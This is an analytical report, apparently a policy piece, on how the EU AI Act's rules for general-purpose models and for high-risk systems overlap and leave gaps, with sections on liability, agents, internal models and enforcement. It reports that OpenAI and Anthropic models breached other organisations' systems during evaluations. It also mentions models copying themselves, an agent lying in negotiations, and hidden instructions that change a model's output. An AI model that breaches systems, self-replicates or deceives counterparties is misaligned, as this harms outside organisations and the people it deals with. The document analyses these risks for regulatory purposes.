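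The guidelines are still in draft. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It appears not to have done so by early December. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not be binding. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists others on substantial modification.

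### Liability for a modified model

The AI Act does not determine who pays compensation when a modified model causes harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by December 2026, covers software and AI. It treats a company as a manufacturer if the company substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. Hacker and Holweg argue for a one-to-one match with the AI Act, so that whoever becomes a new provider by modifying a model also becomes a new manufacturer. They reason that the directive refers to product-safety law for the meaning of "substantial modification", and that the AI Act is the more specific safety law for AI. The new manufacturer would be liable only for defects in the part it changed.

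A single concept would be simpler for companies, but its merit depends on the test used. Under the hybrid test, a company that removed a model's safeguards using little compute would be liable as the manufacturer of the modified model. If courts applied the one-third rule instead, the company normally would not be liable. The European Commission states that its model guidelines do not apply to liability law, which is a reason for courts not to apply the rule. Using a single concept also relies on the analogy with Article 25, because the Act defines substantial modification only for systems.

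The directive would not help rejected applicants either way, because it covers death, personal injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, but not discrimination. For that, they have to rely on national law. Hacker and Holweg suggest deciding whether the developer or the modifier is responsible by comparing the model before and after the change. If the original model treats men and women alike and the fine-tuned one does not, the software firm is responsible. If both discriminate, the two companies may be jointly liable. The firm therefore has good reason to keep access to the original version, which may be difficult if it exists only on the developer's servers.

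## Which risks do both sets of rules miss?

Annex III covers a hiring tool that learns bias from old records, but other products and models can do serious harm without either set of rules requiring anyone to look for it. Some of these gaps are design faults, where lawmakers had the danger in mind but wrote rules that do not cover it. Others are deliberate, because a law against every risk would put heavy duties even on spam filters. Others are delays, where a rule exists but does not apply yet. The design faults matter most here, because a deliberate choice can be unwise without making the regime incoherent.

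### Everyday products on the most capable models

Carey argues that the distinction between models and systems creates a "blind spot". On this account, a model holds only the potential for systemic risk, and products turn that potential into real effects. Suppose a start-up builds a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend, on a systemic-risk model. Annex III does not list companionship, so the app is not high-risk. The start-up has to tell users that they are talking to a machine and mark the output as artificial. It does not have to check whether the app manipulates lonely people, although manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the Code always assess in their models. Companies could therefore put powerful models into products that the Act treats as nearly harmless.

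Carey goes too far in also holding that every system containing such a model necessarily carries the model's systemic risk. A museum chatbot that answers only questions about paintings would give very little help to someone trying to make a weapon. The companion app is a better example because it adds features that the model's developer may never have tested, such as remembering what users confide and sending messages that draw them back.

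The start-up does have one further duty. Meyers and colleagues explain that the EU's general regulation on market surveillance applies to AI systems in every tier. A provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and must cooperate with any investigation, but it does not have to check for such dangers.

The main reply to Carey is that the model developer's duties continue after the app goes on sale, and the text of the Code supports this. In the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, signatories agree to keep assessing a model throughout its life. They run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as when more people gain access or the model gets new "affordances", roughly the tools and permissions through which it can act. They also monitor the model after release and assess it more thoroughly if the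 results are worrying. At least once a year, they review whether their safety framework suits the way people are likely to use their models over the next 12 months. Meyers and colleagues add that the monitoring can draw on users' feedback, and that signatories have to give independent evaluators access.

The reply is weaker for products that the developer cannot see. Signatories need to consider the surrounding software only as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They recognise that it is important to cooperate with the firms that build on their models, but the recital on this point says only that they may agree to share information. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can notice a worrying pattern in the start-up's requests, but it cannot see those requests if the start-up has downloaded the weights and runs the model itself.

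Carey concedes that heavier duties on firms like the start-up could overburden small companies and spread risk management across too many of them. The gap is therefore best understood as a deliberate choice to rely on a few large developers. That choice is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, where most of the danger comes from the model's abilities, but harder to defend for manipulation, which depends heavily on how the product works.

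### When something goes wrong with an ordinary model

The reply to Carey no longer works if the start-up switches to a cheaper general-purpose model without systemic risk, because that model's developer has no duty to monitor it after release. Meyers and colleagues compare what the Act requires of each company once a product is in use. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

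| Company | Monitoring after release | Reports to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an AI system that is not high-risk | No duty | If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Has to run a monitoring system | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Has to monitor use | Serious incidents, after telling the system's provider |
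| Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model | No duty | No duty |
| Provider of a systemic-risk model | Has to assess risks continuously | Serious incidents, without undue delay |

Suppose two start-ups build companion apps on the same ordinary model. A user of one app follows its advice to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller and dies. The start-up may have to inform a national authority, but it does not have to tell the model's developer. If the developer hears of the death, it does not have to investigate, report it or warn the second start-up, whose app may give the same advice. Even the developer of a systemic-risk model has no specific duty to warn its customers. The written agreement under Article 25(4) can create a duty to share information, but only if the product is high-risk.

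Meyers and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have left this out on purpose, to spare smaller developers from watching over their customers' products and to leave responsibility with the company that can best tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the product. That explains why ordinary developers do not have to monitor, so the lack of monitoring looks like a choice. But it does not explain why a developer that already knows of a dangerous fault may keep quiet. This looks like a design fault, since passing on a warning takes little effort and a single start-up cannot see that other products share the problem. Samwald and colleagues justify early record-keeping on the grounds that information about the causes of an incident is often scattered, and companies may lose or overwrite it before they learn of the harm, which is equally true of small models.

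Meyers and colleagues think online platforms that host models could spread news of incidents, weaknesses and updates. Microsoft's catalogue, for example, offers business customers more than 1,700 models. But the Act has no clear role for these platforms. Its definition of a distributor, in the text that Osborne Clarke marked up, covers companies that make an AI system available, whereas the platforms mostly offer models. Treating them as providers would not work either, because they did not develop the models and could not document them.

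### Capable models below the compute line

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, in a product that Annex III does not list, can escape the heavier duties in both sets of rules. Many models fall below that threshold. Carey gives a figure of about 25 models above it in 2025, but 63 at the level of 10^24 FLOP as early as December 2024. Carey's example of a dangerous model, one inside critical infrastructure, does not show a gap, because Annex III lists critical infrastructure and the high-risk rules should cover a system that serves as a safety component there.

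Fake nude pictures were a gap in the rules until this month, when the ninth prohibition began to apply. The Omnibus's recitals give examples of the safeguards providers now need, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. Providers can still develop the underlying ability to make images. Because the ban applies to AI systems, it may not cover a developer that publishes only an image model's weights.

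Lawmakers could write this ban because they could describe the harm precisely. That is harder when the danger comes from a general skill. For example, a security firm might sell a program that searches software for weaknesses so that customers can test their own networks, and criminals might buy the program too. It runs on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, but only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess those risks. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic-risk model if it matched the best on the market. If it is only as good at hacking as the best models were two years ago, it probably does not qualify on its capabilities, although it is no less dangerous than they were.

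One defence of this gap is that imposing duties on one more developer achieves little once many models have the same dangerous capability, particularly if defenders can use those models to repair their software. This is plausible for hacking, but less so for biological weapons, since developing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing a program. Where this defence fails, the gap is a design fault that comes from defining dangerous capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day.

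### Models that know only biology

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can help researchers develop medicines, but it may also help someone make a biological weapon. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They relied on the model's documentation and did no experiments. They acknowledge that researchers disagree, and cite one group that considers today's biological tools unlikely to add much real-world risk.

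Annex III does not list protein design, so the use-based rules do not cover it. The model rules apply only to general-purpose models. ESM3 does not meet the Commission's usual criterion for those because it works with proteins, not human language. The Commission looks at language because it considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The same reasoning would exclude other biological models, such as AlphaFold.

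Qureshi and colleagues find that the Act itself leaves more room than the guidelines to count ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, is above the size suggested in Recital 98. It also performs several distinct tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure and designing a new protein. The Act does not settle whether a wide range of tasks within one science is enough to qualify.

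Part of their argument seems to rest on a mistake, however. They report that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, on 771 billion tokens, and so exceeds the Commission's line of 10^23 about tenfold. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token gives a much lower figure for one pass through that data:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The developer would have had to go through the data about 165 times to reach the reported amount of training computation with the smallest version. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would reach it in two or three passes, so the figure probably belongs to that one. The smallest version would then fall below the Commission's computation threshold, and it also does not generate language. This matters because the smallest version is the only one anyone can download. The larger ones run on the company's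 servers, behind a safety filter.

The Commission could designate a version of ESM3 as a systemic-risk model, but only if it first accepted that the model is general-purpose. It is free to do so, since its guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 2(6) may also prevent it from designating a version released purely for research, because the article excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Other EU law does not currently fill the gap. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses do not list the weights of biological models.

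The clearest design fault is that a model handling only biological sequences cannot easily be classified as a systemic-risk model, even though Recital 110 names biological weapons among the systemic risks and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. The model rules still cover part of the danger, because a novice trying to make a biological weapon would probably also need help from a language model, and the most capable language models are systemic-risk models.

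### AI agents

An AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Both sets of rules can apply to an agent, but Meyers and colleagues conclude that agents fit badly into both.

A small company might use one agent to sort invoices, shortlist job applicants and negotiate prices with a supplier by email. Annex III lists only the shortlisting, while the negotiation brings in transparency duties because the agent is dealing with a person. The applicable rules change with the task, but the provider has to define the agent's intended purpose before selling it. If the provider designs the agent to meet the high-risk requirements at all times, it also applies them to uses where they aren't mandatory. If the provider's instructions rule out hiring, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system when it uses the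 agent to shortlist applicants.

Some of the high-risk requirements also suit agents badly. A provider can measure a tool's accuracy when its task has a right answer, but a negotiation has none, and an agent may get a better price by withholding information or lying. Meyers and colleagues expect regulators to face general ethical questions, such as when a lie is acceptable, that the Act's requirements for single tasks do not address.

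Much of the risk also depends on the deployer, the company that decides whether the agent can only prepare payments or also send them, which files it can open, and when a person has to approve its actions. But the Act puts most duties on providers, and the deployer's duties to follow instructions and monitor the system apply only to high-risk systems. So under the Act, a company can give an agent free access to its bank account for a purpose not listed as high-risk without assessing what might go wrong.

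The compute presumption doesn't help, because training compute doesn't measure an agent's tools or permissions. It may also miss agents made of several models. Suppose a developer connects ten specialised models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission counts each model's compute separately unless the developer merges their weights. None of the ten reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even if together they perform as well as a single model far above it.

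The existing rules offer partial answers. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding on a designation, and signatories of the Code can treat new tools as a reason to retest a model. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an agent that its provider advertises for every purpose could also be high-risk from the start. Meyers and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee all the risks before release, so they put more weight on monitoring, incident reports and supervised testing. They would have regulators first observe how well contracts and existing duties control the risks.

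That advice dates from November 2025, when most agents could still be described as pilot projects, and it is less persuasive now that agents are widely available. It also depends on information about incidents, which developers of ordinary models do not have to collect or share. The poor fit is a design fault, because the use-based rules rely on a purpose that the provider fixes in advance, while people buy agents largely to handle tasks as they arise.

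### Models that stay inside the company

The model rules bind companies that place a model on the Union market. The text from Osborne Clarke defines this as supplying the model there for the first time, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) excludes all research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions. Recital 97 adds that the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

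A company could train a model far above the compute threshold, keep it in-house, and let its engineers use it to write software or train other models. If the engineers work in the Union and use the model through an internal tool, that tool is an AI system put into service for the company's own use. The rules on uses then apply in principle, but Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include programming or AI research. The company could also argue that the model rules do not apply because it only uses the model internally, although it is unclear whether work on its next commercial model counts as "essential" to a product.

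This exclusion makes sense in product-safety law, because a faulty lift cannot hurt the public while still in the factory, but a model on a computer network can do harm before anyone sells it. Recital 110 mentions models copying themselves or training other models, and both can happen inside a laboratory. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes incidents disclosed in July 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic breached other organisations' systems during evaluations.

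The Act's rules on models deal well with risks that arise before release, if the model is headed for the market. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its use. Under the Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues), signatories consider the models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. They carry out a full risk assessment before release, and they confirm their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Employees can also report problems anonymously to the AI Office.

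These safeguards work less well for a model that the company never intends to sell. The company probably has no duty to notify the Commission of such a model, and the Code is voluntary. It could also cite Article 2(8) if the AI Office asked about a particular test. Lawmakers deliberately left this gap to keep research free, but that choice is hard to reconcile with their own list of systemic risks, some of which do not depend on a release.

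### The wait for the high-risk rules

Until 2 December 2027, the software firm can sell its CV-ranking tool without managing its risks, checking its training data or designing it for human oversight. The model rules already apply, so the developer of the underlying model has to give the firm the documentation it needs to meet its duties under the Act, although most of those duties do not apply to the firm yet.

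The delay also covers Article 25, because it is in the same part of the Act as the requirements for the tool itself. This postpones the written agreements with suppliers and the rules that can turn an employer into a provider. The European Union did not postpone the articles on monitoring and serious incidents, which are in a different part. But those articles concern high-risk systems, so they probably have no effect until the provision that determines which systems are high-risk starts to apply.

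The delay also weakens the case for the Code's priorities. The Code leaves discrimination out of the four risks that companies must always assess, which is easier to defend if the high-risk rules protect job applicants. For now, neither the model rules nor the use-based rules require anyone to test the tool for bias, unless the model's developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk.

Data protection law, anti-discrimination law, and the Act's own prohibitions and transparency duties, which already apply, do give applicants some protection. The Omnibus also lets the firm process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but the Act does not require the firm to do this before December 2027.

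At least the wait has an end. Because lawmakers chose fixed dates, the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

Part of the gap could outlast the delay, however, because systems already on the market before the rules apply are exempt as long as their design stays the same. Under the recitals of the Omnibus, one unit on the market in time qualifies a design for the exemption. If the firm sells its tool to a single customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others without meeting the high-risk requirements. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring such systems to market. The exemption may not last long for tools built on language models, because developers retire old models and the firm will eventually have to switch to a new one. Switching models looks like a significant change of design, although the Omnibus does not settle the question.

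## Where do the two sets of rules cover the same thing twice?

Lawmakers intended a company that builds its own model into its own product to owe both sets of duties. Under Recital 97, selling the product also places the model on the market, so Chapter V's duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, adds that offering access through an API, an interface that lets other software use the product, also counts. Without this rule, a developer could avoid Chapter V by never selling its model separately, while a competitor that licensed an identical model to other firms would have to comply.

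Few companies will ever have to do everything twice, because that happens only when the same company provides both the model and the system, the model poses systemic risk, and the system is high-risk. If the model poses no systemic risk, Article 55 does not apply and little besides the documentation overlaps. No company will face the full duplication until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. After that, it will fall mostly on a handful of frontier developers. How often it does will depend on whether the Commission's final guidelines treat broadly advertised assistants as high-risk.

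### The paired duties

The table compares the duties of a company that provides both the model and the system, based on Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act.

| Pair | What the company examines | Deadline and recipient | Does the same work satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management: Article 9 and Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Article 9: the system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 55: the model's systemic risks, whatever the use | Both run throughout the life of the system or model. Signatories of the Code also report on the model to the AI Office before release | Partly: the company can share staff, tools and some results, but the main tests differ |
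| Documentation: Annex IV and Annex XI | Annex IV: the whole product. Annex XI: the model | Annex IV: ready before sale, for the authorities and outside assessors. Annex XI: on request, for the AI Office and national authorities | Partly: the description of the model can go into both files |
| Serious incidents: Article 73 and Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73: harm linked to the system. Article 55: harm linked to the model | Article 73: 2, 10 or 15 days, to a national authority or the AI Office. Article 55: "without undue delay", to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Largely |
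| Accuracy and cybersecurity: Article 15 and Article 55(1)(d) | Article 15: whether the system is accurate and resists manipulation. Article 55: whether the model and its infrastructure are secure | No regular report under either | Only for security, and only in part |
| Fines: Articles 99 and 101 | Article 99: breaches of the use-based rules. Article 101: breaches of the model rules | Up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, including those of the model rules | Does not apply, but one failure can breach both |

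The two risk-management duties require different tests, although they look like the most obvious duplication. Suppose that in 2028 a company uses its own systemic-risk model in software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a listed high-risk use. Article 9 requires it to test the software against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, for instance to check whether it ranks a stroke lower when the caller has a strong accent. Article 55 requires it to find out whether the model would help someone attack a power grid. The company can't substitute one result for the other, but some evidence is useful for both, such as how easily a hidden instruction in the input can change the output.

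The two duties also differ in scope. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. Article 55 has no such limit and also covers risks from the model's development.

Documentation involves more real repetition. According to ALLAI, before releasing a model, signatories of the Code submit a Safety and Security Model Report that describes the model and how they assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The same facts may therefore appear in this report, the Annex XI file and the system's own file, and the company has to update all three when the model changes. A small company that trains an ordinary general-purpose model and sells a hiring tool built on it needs two files. It can use a simplified form for the hiring tool, but the Act does not provide one for the model.

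Incident reporting is the closest match. Article 73 gives the provider of a high-risk system 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the law firm act legal's summary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, shows that the Code uses the same three periods. The Code adds a fourth period of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. Article 73 has no equivalent, because a stolen model can be dangerous without any system malfunctioning.

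If a caller dies because the software ranked the call too low, the company therefore has 10 days to report the death under both duties. Both reports go to the AI Office, because the Omnibus redirected incident reports there for most high-risk systems built on the provider's own model. The follow-up differs. For the model, a signatory updates its report every four weeks, sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, and has to analyse which model outputs led to the harm. For the system, Article 73 requires a complete report, a risk assessment and corrective action, but sets no fixed intervals. A single report could satisfy both duties if it contained everything either requires, but the Commission's template covers only incidents involving systemic-risk models.

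The security duties protect against different attackers. Article 15 is mainly about people who try to change what a system does, for example by planting false examples in its training data. Article 55 also covers physical infrastructure, and so protects against people who try to steal a copy of the model. The model rules have no equivalent of Article 15's duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which makes sense because accuracy means little until someone has chosen a task.

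Lawmakers have done much more to reduce duplication between the use-based rules and other EU laws than between the Act's two sets of rules. A medical-device maker can write a single set of technical documentation to cover both laws, and Article 9(10) lets a company that already manages risks under another EU law combine the procedures. A system that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The Omnibus goes further by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where equivalent product laws can replace parts of the high-risk rules.

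No similar provision connects the high-risk rules with Chapter V. Article 9(10) refers to "other relevant provisions of Union law", which could in theory include Article 55, but the recitals of the Omnibus discuss that article only as a way to combine the Act with product legislation. A company can use one test report for both purposes, but it has no assurance that the authorities will accept it. This defect would be fairly easy to fix. Meyers and colleagues suggest giving one company the main responsibility before sale to avoid duplicated compliance, but that would not help a company that already holds both roles.

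### An image generator and the new ban

The clearest overlap today is outside the rules on high-risk systems. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that can write text and make pictures, and sells it in its own image app. All the model duties apply, including those for systemic risk, because the training compute is above the threshold. Under the use-based rules, the company must also mark the pictures as artificial. Since 2 December 2026, those rules have also banned it from selling the app if the app can produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material and lacks adequate safeguards.

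The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include this ban. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council added it in its negotiating mandate of March 2026, with "nudifier apps" in mind, and Parliament proposed an equivalent at the same time. An app sold for undressing people in photographs is easy to judge by its purpose, but the image app is harder to judge because its maker intends it for advertising and illustration.

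The authorities therefore have to apply the ban's other test, on foreseeable results and missing safeguards. Forbidden pictures count only if users can get them without significant technical modification. The safeguards have to reliably prevent such pictures and correct misuse that the company observes or others report.

Suppose testers send the app 1,000 requests to undress a person in a photograph and 600 succeed, so the result is plainly reproducible. The company then trains the model to refuse and adds a filter, after which 30 requests succeed. Neither Article 5 nor the recitals set an acceptable rate. According to Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The company's 30 will be hard to defend if the best competing apps let through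 5 requests in 1,000, which would mean 25,000 fewer pictures per million attempts.

Users who reword a request to get around the filter also count, because the company should foresee that. A user who retrains a downloaded copy until it no longer refuses has probably made a significant technical modification, which falls outside the test.

The ban adds something close to a capability test to the use-based rules. Several of the older prohibitions apply to a seller only if it markets the system "for this specific purpose", as with software that infers workers' emotions. The two on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people are broader, covering systems with either a harmful objective or a harmful effect. The new ban goes further still, because the authorities can find a breach based on what a system can do, before anyone has misused it.

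It still differs from the test for systemic-risk models, because the law prohibits the ability only when the safeguards are missing. Under the model rules, a high level of capability normally places a model in the stricter class, and safeguards come afterwards.

The second difference is in how the rules compare a provider with its competitors. The systemic-risk class is defined relative to the best models, so a provider's duties can lighten as other companies' models improve. The ban compares safeguards instead, so a provider has to do more when other companies' safeguards improve. The ban seems better designed on this point, because a picture harms the person in it just as much whether or not a stronger model exists.

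The company may not have to do this test twice. Sexual deepfakes are probably not a risk specific to the most advanced models, so the company could leave them out of its assessment of systemic risks. The refusal training and the filter are still useful under both sets of rules, because a way around them for one purpose often works for another.

### Models inside very large platforms

Lawmakers wrote one measure against duplication that covers both models and systems, but it relies on a different law. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118* deals with AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, which already have to assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. To that extent, the authorities should presume that the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act are fulfilled. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge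 and are identified in the model.

The presumption became much more important on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of ChatGPT's total audience there. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), OpenAI must comply by January 2027. It must then assess risks every year and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on them.

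Suppose OpenAI finds that ChatGPT gives false answers about how to vote. The Digital Services Act names harm to elections as a risk, so one assessment should be enough. If the model behind ChatGPT could copy itself to other computers, the exception would apply and OpenAI would have to assess that risk under the AI Act, because it has little to do with a search engine and the Digital Services Act does not name it. The presumption also covers a model only to the extent that it is part of the platform. OpenAI sells other companies access to its models, and a risk assessment of ChatGPT would not cover what those customers do with them.

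It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it searches the web and also answers from the model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If it is not one, the presumption would cover even less. The underlying difficulty, according to The Next Web, is that lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act for companies that handle other people's material, while a chatbot produces its own.

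The exception depends on somebody identifying an uncovered risk in the model, but a company that relies on the presumption has less reason to look for one. The recitals of the Omnibus partly fix this weakness. They describe the platform's risk assessment as the "first point of entry" for judging an AI system built into it, but leave the AI Office free to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. They also allow for an assessment under the AI Act that already exists or runs in parallel, which would make little sense if the presumption removed the duty altogether. The presumption appears only in a recital, with no matching article, so a company would be unwise to rely on it alone.

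The Omnibus adds some repetition. Under Recital 32, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects the company's rights of defence, but a company that refuses may have to produce the same test results twice.

### One failure, two punishments

If the image app keeps producing sexual deepfakes, the company may have broken the ban in Article 5. If the same failed refusal training also let users make fake videos that could disrupt an election, the company may also have neglected a systemic risk under Article 55. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €700 million for the first breach and €300 million for the second. The Act sets no joint ceiling on the two fines. If the app were part of a very large platform, a further fine under the Digital Services Act could reach 6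 per cent of turnover, or €600 million.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights limits such combinations. Under the principle of *ne bis in idem*, nobody may face criminal trial or punishment twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice also applies this principle to administrative fines that are criminal in nature because of their purpose and severity, and fines of this size very probably are. The principle applies when the company and the facts are the same, even if the two provisions have different names and aims.

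The principle has exceptions. In its 2022 *bpost* judgment, the Court considered the case of a Belgian postal company that had faced proceedings from its postal regulator and then from the competition authority over the same discount system. The Court accepted that a second case can be lawful if clear rules make it foreseeable, the two laws pursue different legitimate aims, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty fits the seriousness of the offence.

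For the image app, the AI Office handles both breaches because the company built the app on its own model. If the office decides them together, there is no second trial, and the only question is whether the total fine is proportionate. If it fines the company under the ban and opens a case about the model after that decision has become final, it would have to justify the second case, which would be difficult because it had all the facts the first time.

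Often the facts will differ, and then two fines are unobjectionable. Weak safeguards and a missing summary of training content are separate failures, even if both concern the same model. A user who makes a deepfake for business purposes and the company that failed to prevent it are different offenders. The principle is more likely to apply to a missed incident report. If the company in the emergency-call example tells nobody about the death, it breaks two duties, though one message to one office could have met both.

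The Omnibus recitals address two other combinations. A company whose app produces child sexual abuse material may face criminal prosecution as well as a fine under the AI Act, and under Recital 15 member states must respect *ne bis in idem*. For platforms, Recital 32 provides that authorities should take earlier final fines for the same conduct into account, so that the total stays proportionate. Article 99 has a similar instruction for fines under the use-based rules, while Article 101 requires proportionality but does not mention earlier fines. The recitals do not discuss the case where one company breaks both the model rules and the use-based rules, which is odd, since Recital 97 makes that combination likely.

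### Duties that could conflict

A company can do similar work twice, at extra cost. But two situations come close to a contradiction, where obeying one duty would break another.

The first concerns testing. A company has to attack its own safeguards to show that they work, and Article 55 already requires adversarial testing of systemic-risk models. For sexual deepfakes, testers can use pictures of people who have consented. They have no such option for child sexual abuse material, because making it is the offence. Recital 13 of the Omnibus allows tests of compliance with the ban where national law has a "without right" defence, which protects people who handle such material for a legitimate reason. The company's legal position therefore depends on the country where it tests. Where the defence is missing or unclear, it may have to test indirectly, for instance by checking separately whether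 the app makes sexual pictures and whether it makes realistic pictures of children. This conflict is with criminal law, and a company would face it under the ban even if Chapter V did not exist.

The second concerns repairs after an incident. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before making any change during the investigation that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider of a systemic-risk model must report possible corrective measures, and the quickest one may be to update the model, which also changes the system. A company in both roles can avoid the conflict by informing the AI Office first and keeping a copy of the old version.

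Investigating a failure is harder when the model runs in other firms' products. The developer may, for good reasons, replace a faulty model within hours, while a customer is still trying to find out why its system failed. The version that caused the harm may then no longer be available to investigators, even if neither company has broken a rule.

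## Who enforces the rules on a model and on the systems built from it?

If a hiring tool ranks applicants unfairly because of a fault in the model inside it, an investigator needs powers over both the tool and the model. The Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on every general-purpose model. Either the AI Office or a national market surveillance authority enforces the rules on the tool. Member states have notified around 2,000 such authorities, according to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*.

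### The Commission's powers over models

Article 88 gives the Commission sole authority to enforce Chapter V. A national authority cannot fine OpenAI for lacking a copyright policy, for example, but it can ask the Commission to act. The EU AI Act Newsletter explains that the AI Office can then demand technical documentation and reports on the model under Article 91, and have independent experts evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require the provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses a request for information or access can be fined under Article 101.

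A Commission regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how evaluations work (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The Commission can ask for anything from ordinary API access to the model's source code, its weights and the servers that host it, including more access than the provider's own employees have. It can also tell the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't see the test questions and prepare its model for them. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission checks whether the expert has had contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months.

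The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, in particular to keep a model off the market. It can do this before opening formal proceedings, on the basis of prima facie evidence. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention this power, and a provider might argue in court that a regulation on procedure cannot create a power to block a release. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that interim measures only let it do so earlier.

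### National authorities' powers over systems

National authorities enforce the rules on AI uses with the powers they already have over other products. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the Act also gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and their other checks have proved insufficient.

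Existing regulators cover their own sectors. The authority for medical devices supervises AI in those devices, and the financial supervisor covers high-risk AI that banks use in direct connection with financial services. For AI used in policing, migration, justice and elections, member states must choose the data protection authority or a body with similar independence. The Act sets no such rule for hiring, so each member state decides who supervises AI used there.

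### Article 75 before and after the Omnibus

The main exception to national supervision is in Article 75. The original version, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The article did not expressly exclude the national authorities. It also referred to a single provider, so a developer could perhaps have avoided it by having a sister company make the system.

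The version now in force, the European Commission's *Article 75*, gives the AI Office sole authority in two situations. The first is when the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. The second is when the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who made the model.

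The rule on systems built on the provider's own model has four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that banks, police forces or border authorities provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

Recital 31 of the Omnibus explains that national authorities should keep their responsibility particularly where a sector already has its own supervision.

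The AI Office's exclusive competence covers providers, but it covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. The AI Office therefore supervises a developer in both roles if it uses its own tool to recruit engineers, while a national authority supervises a supermarket chain that uses the same tool.

The AI Office must notify the national authority before it bans or recalls a system in that country. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to look into it. The office then has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it will not.

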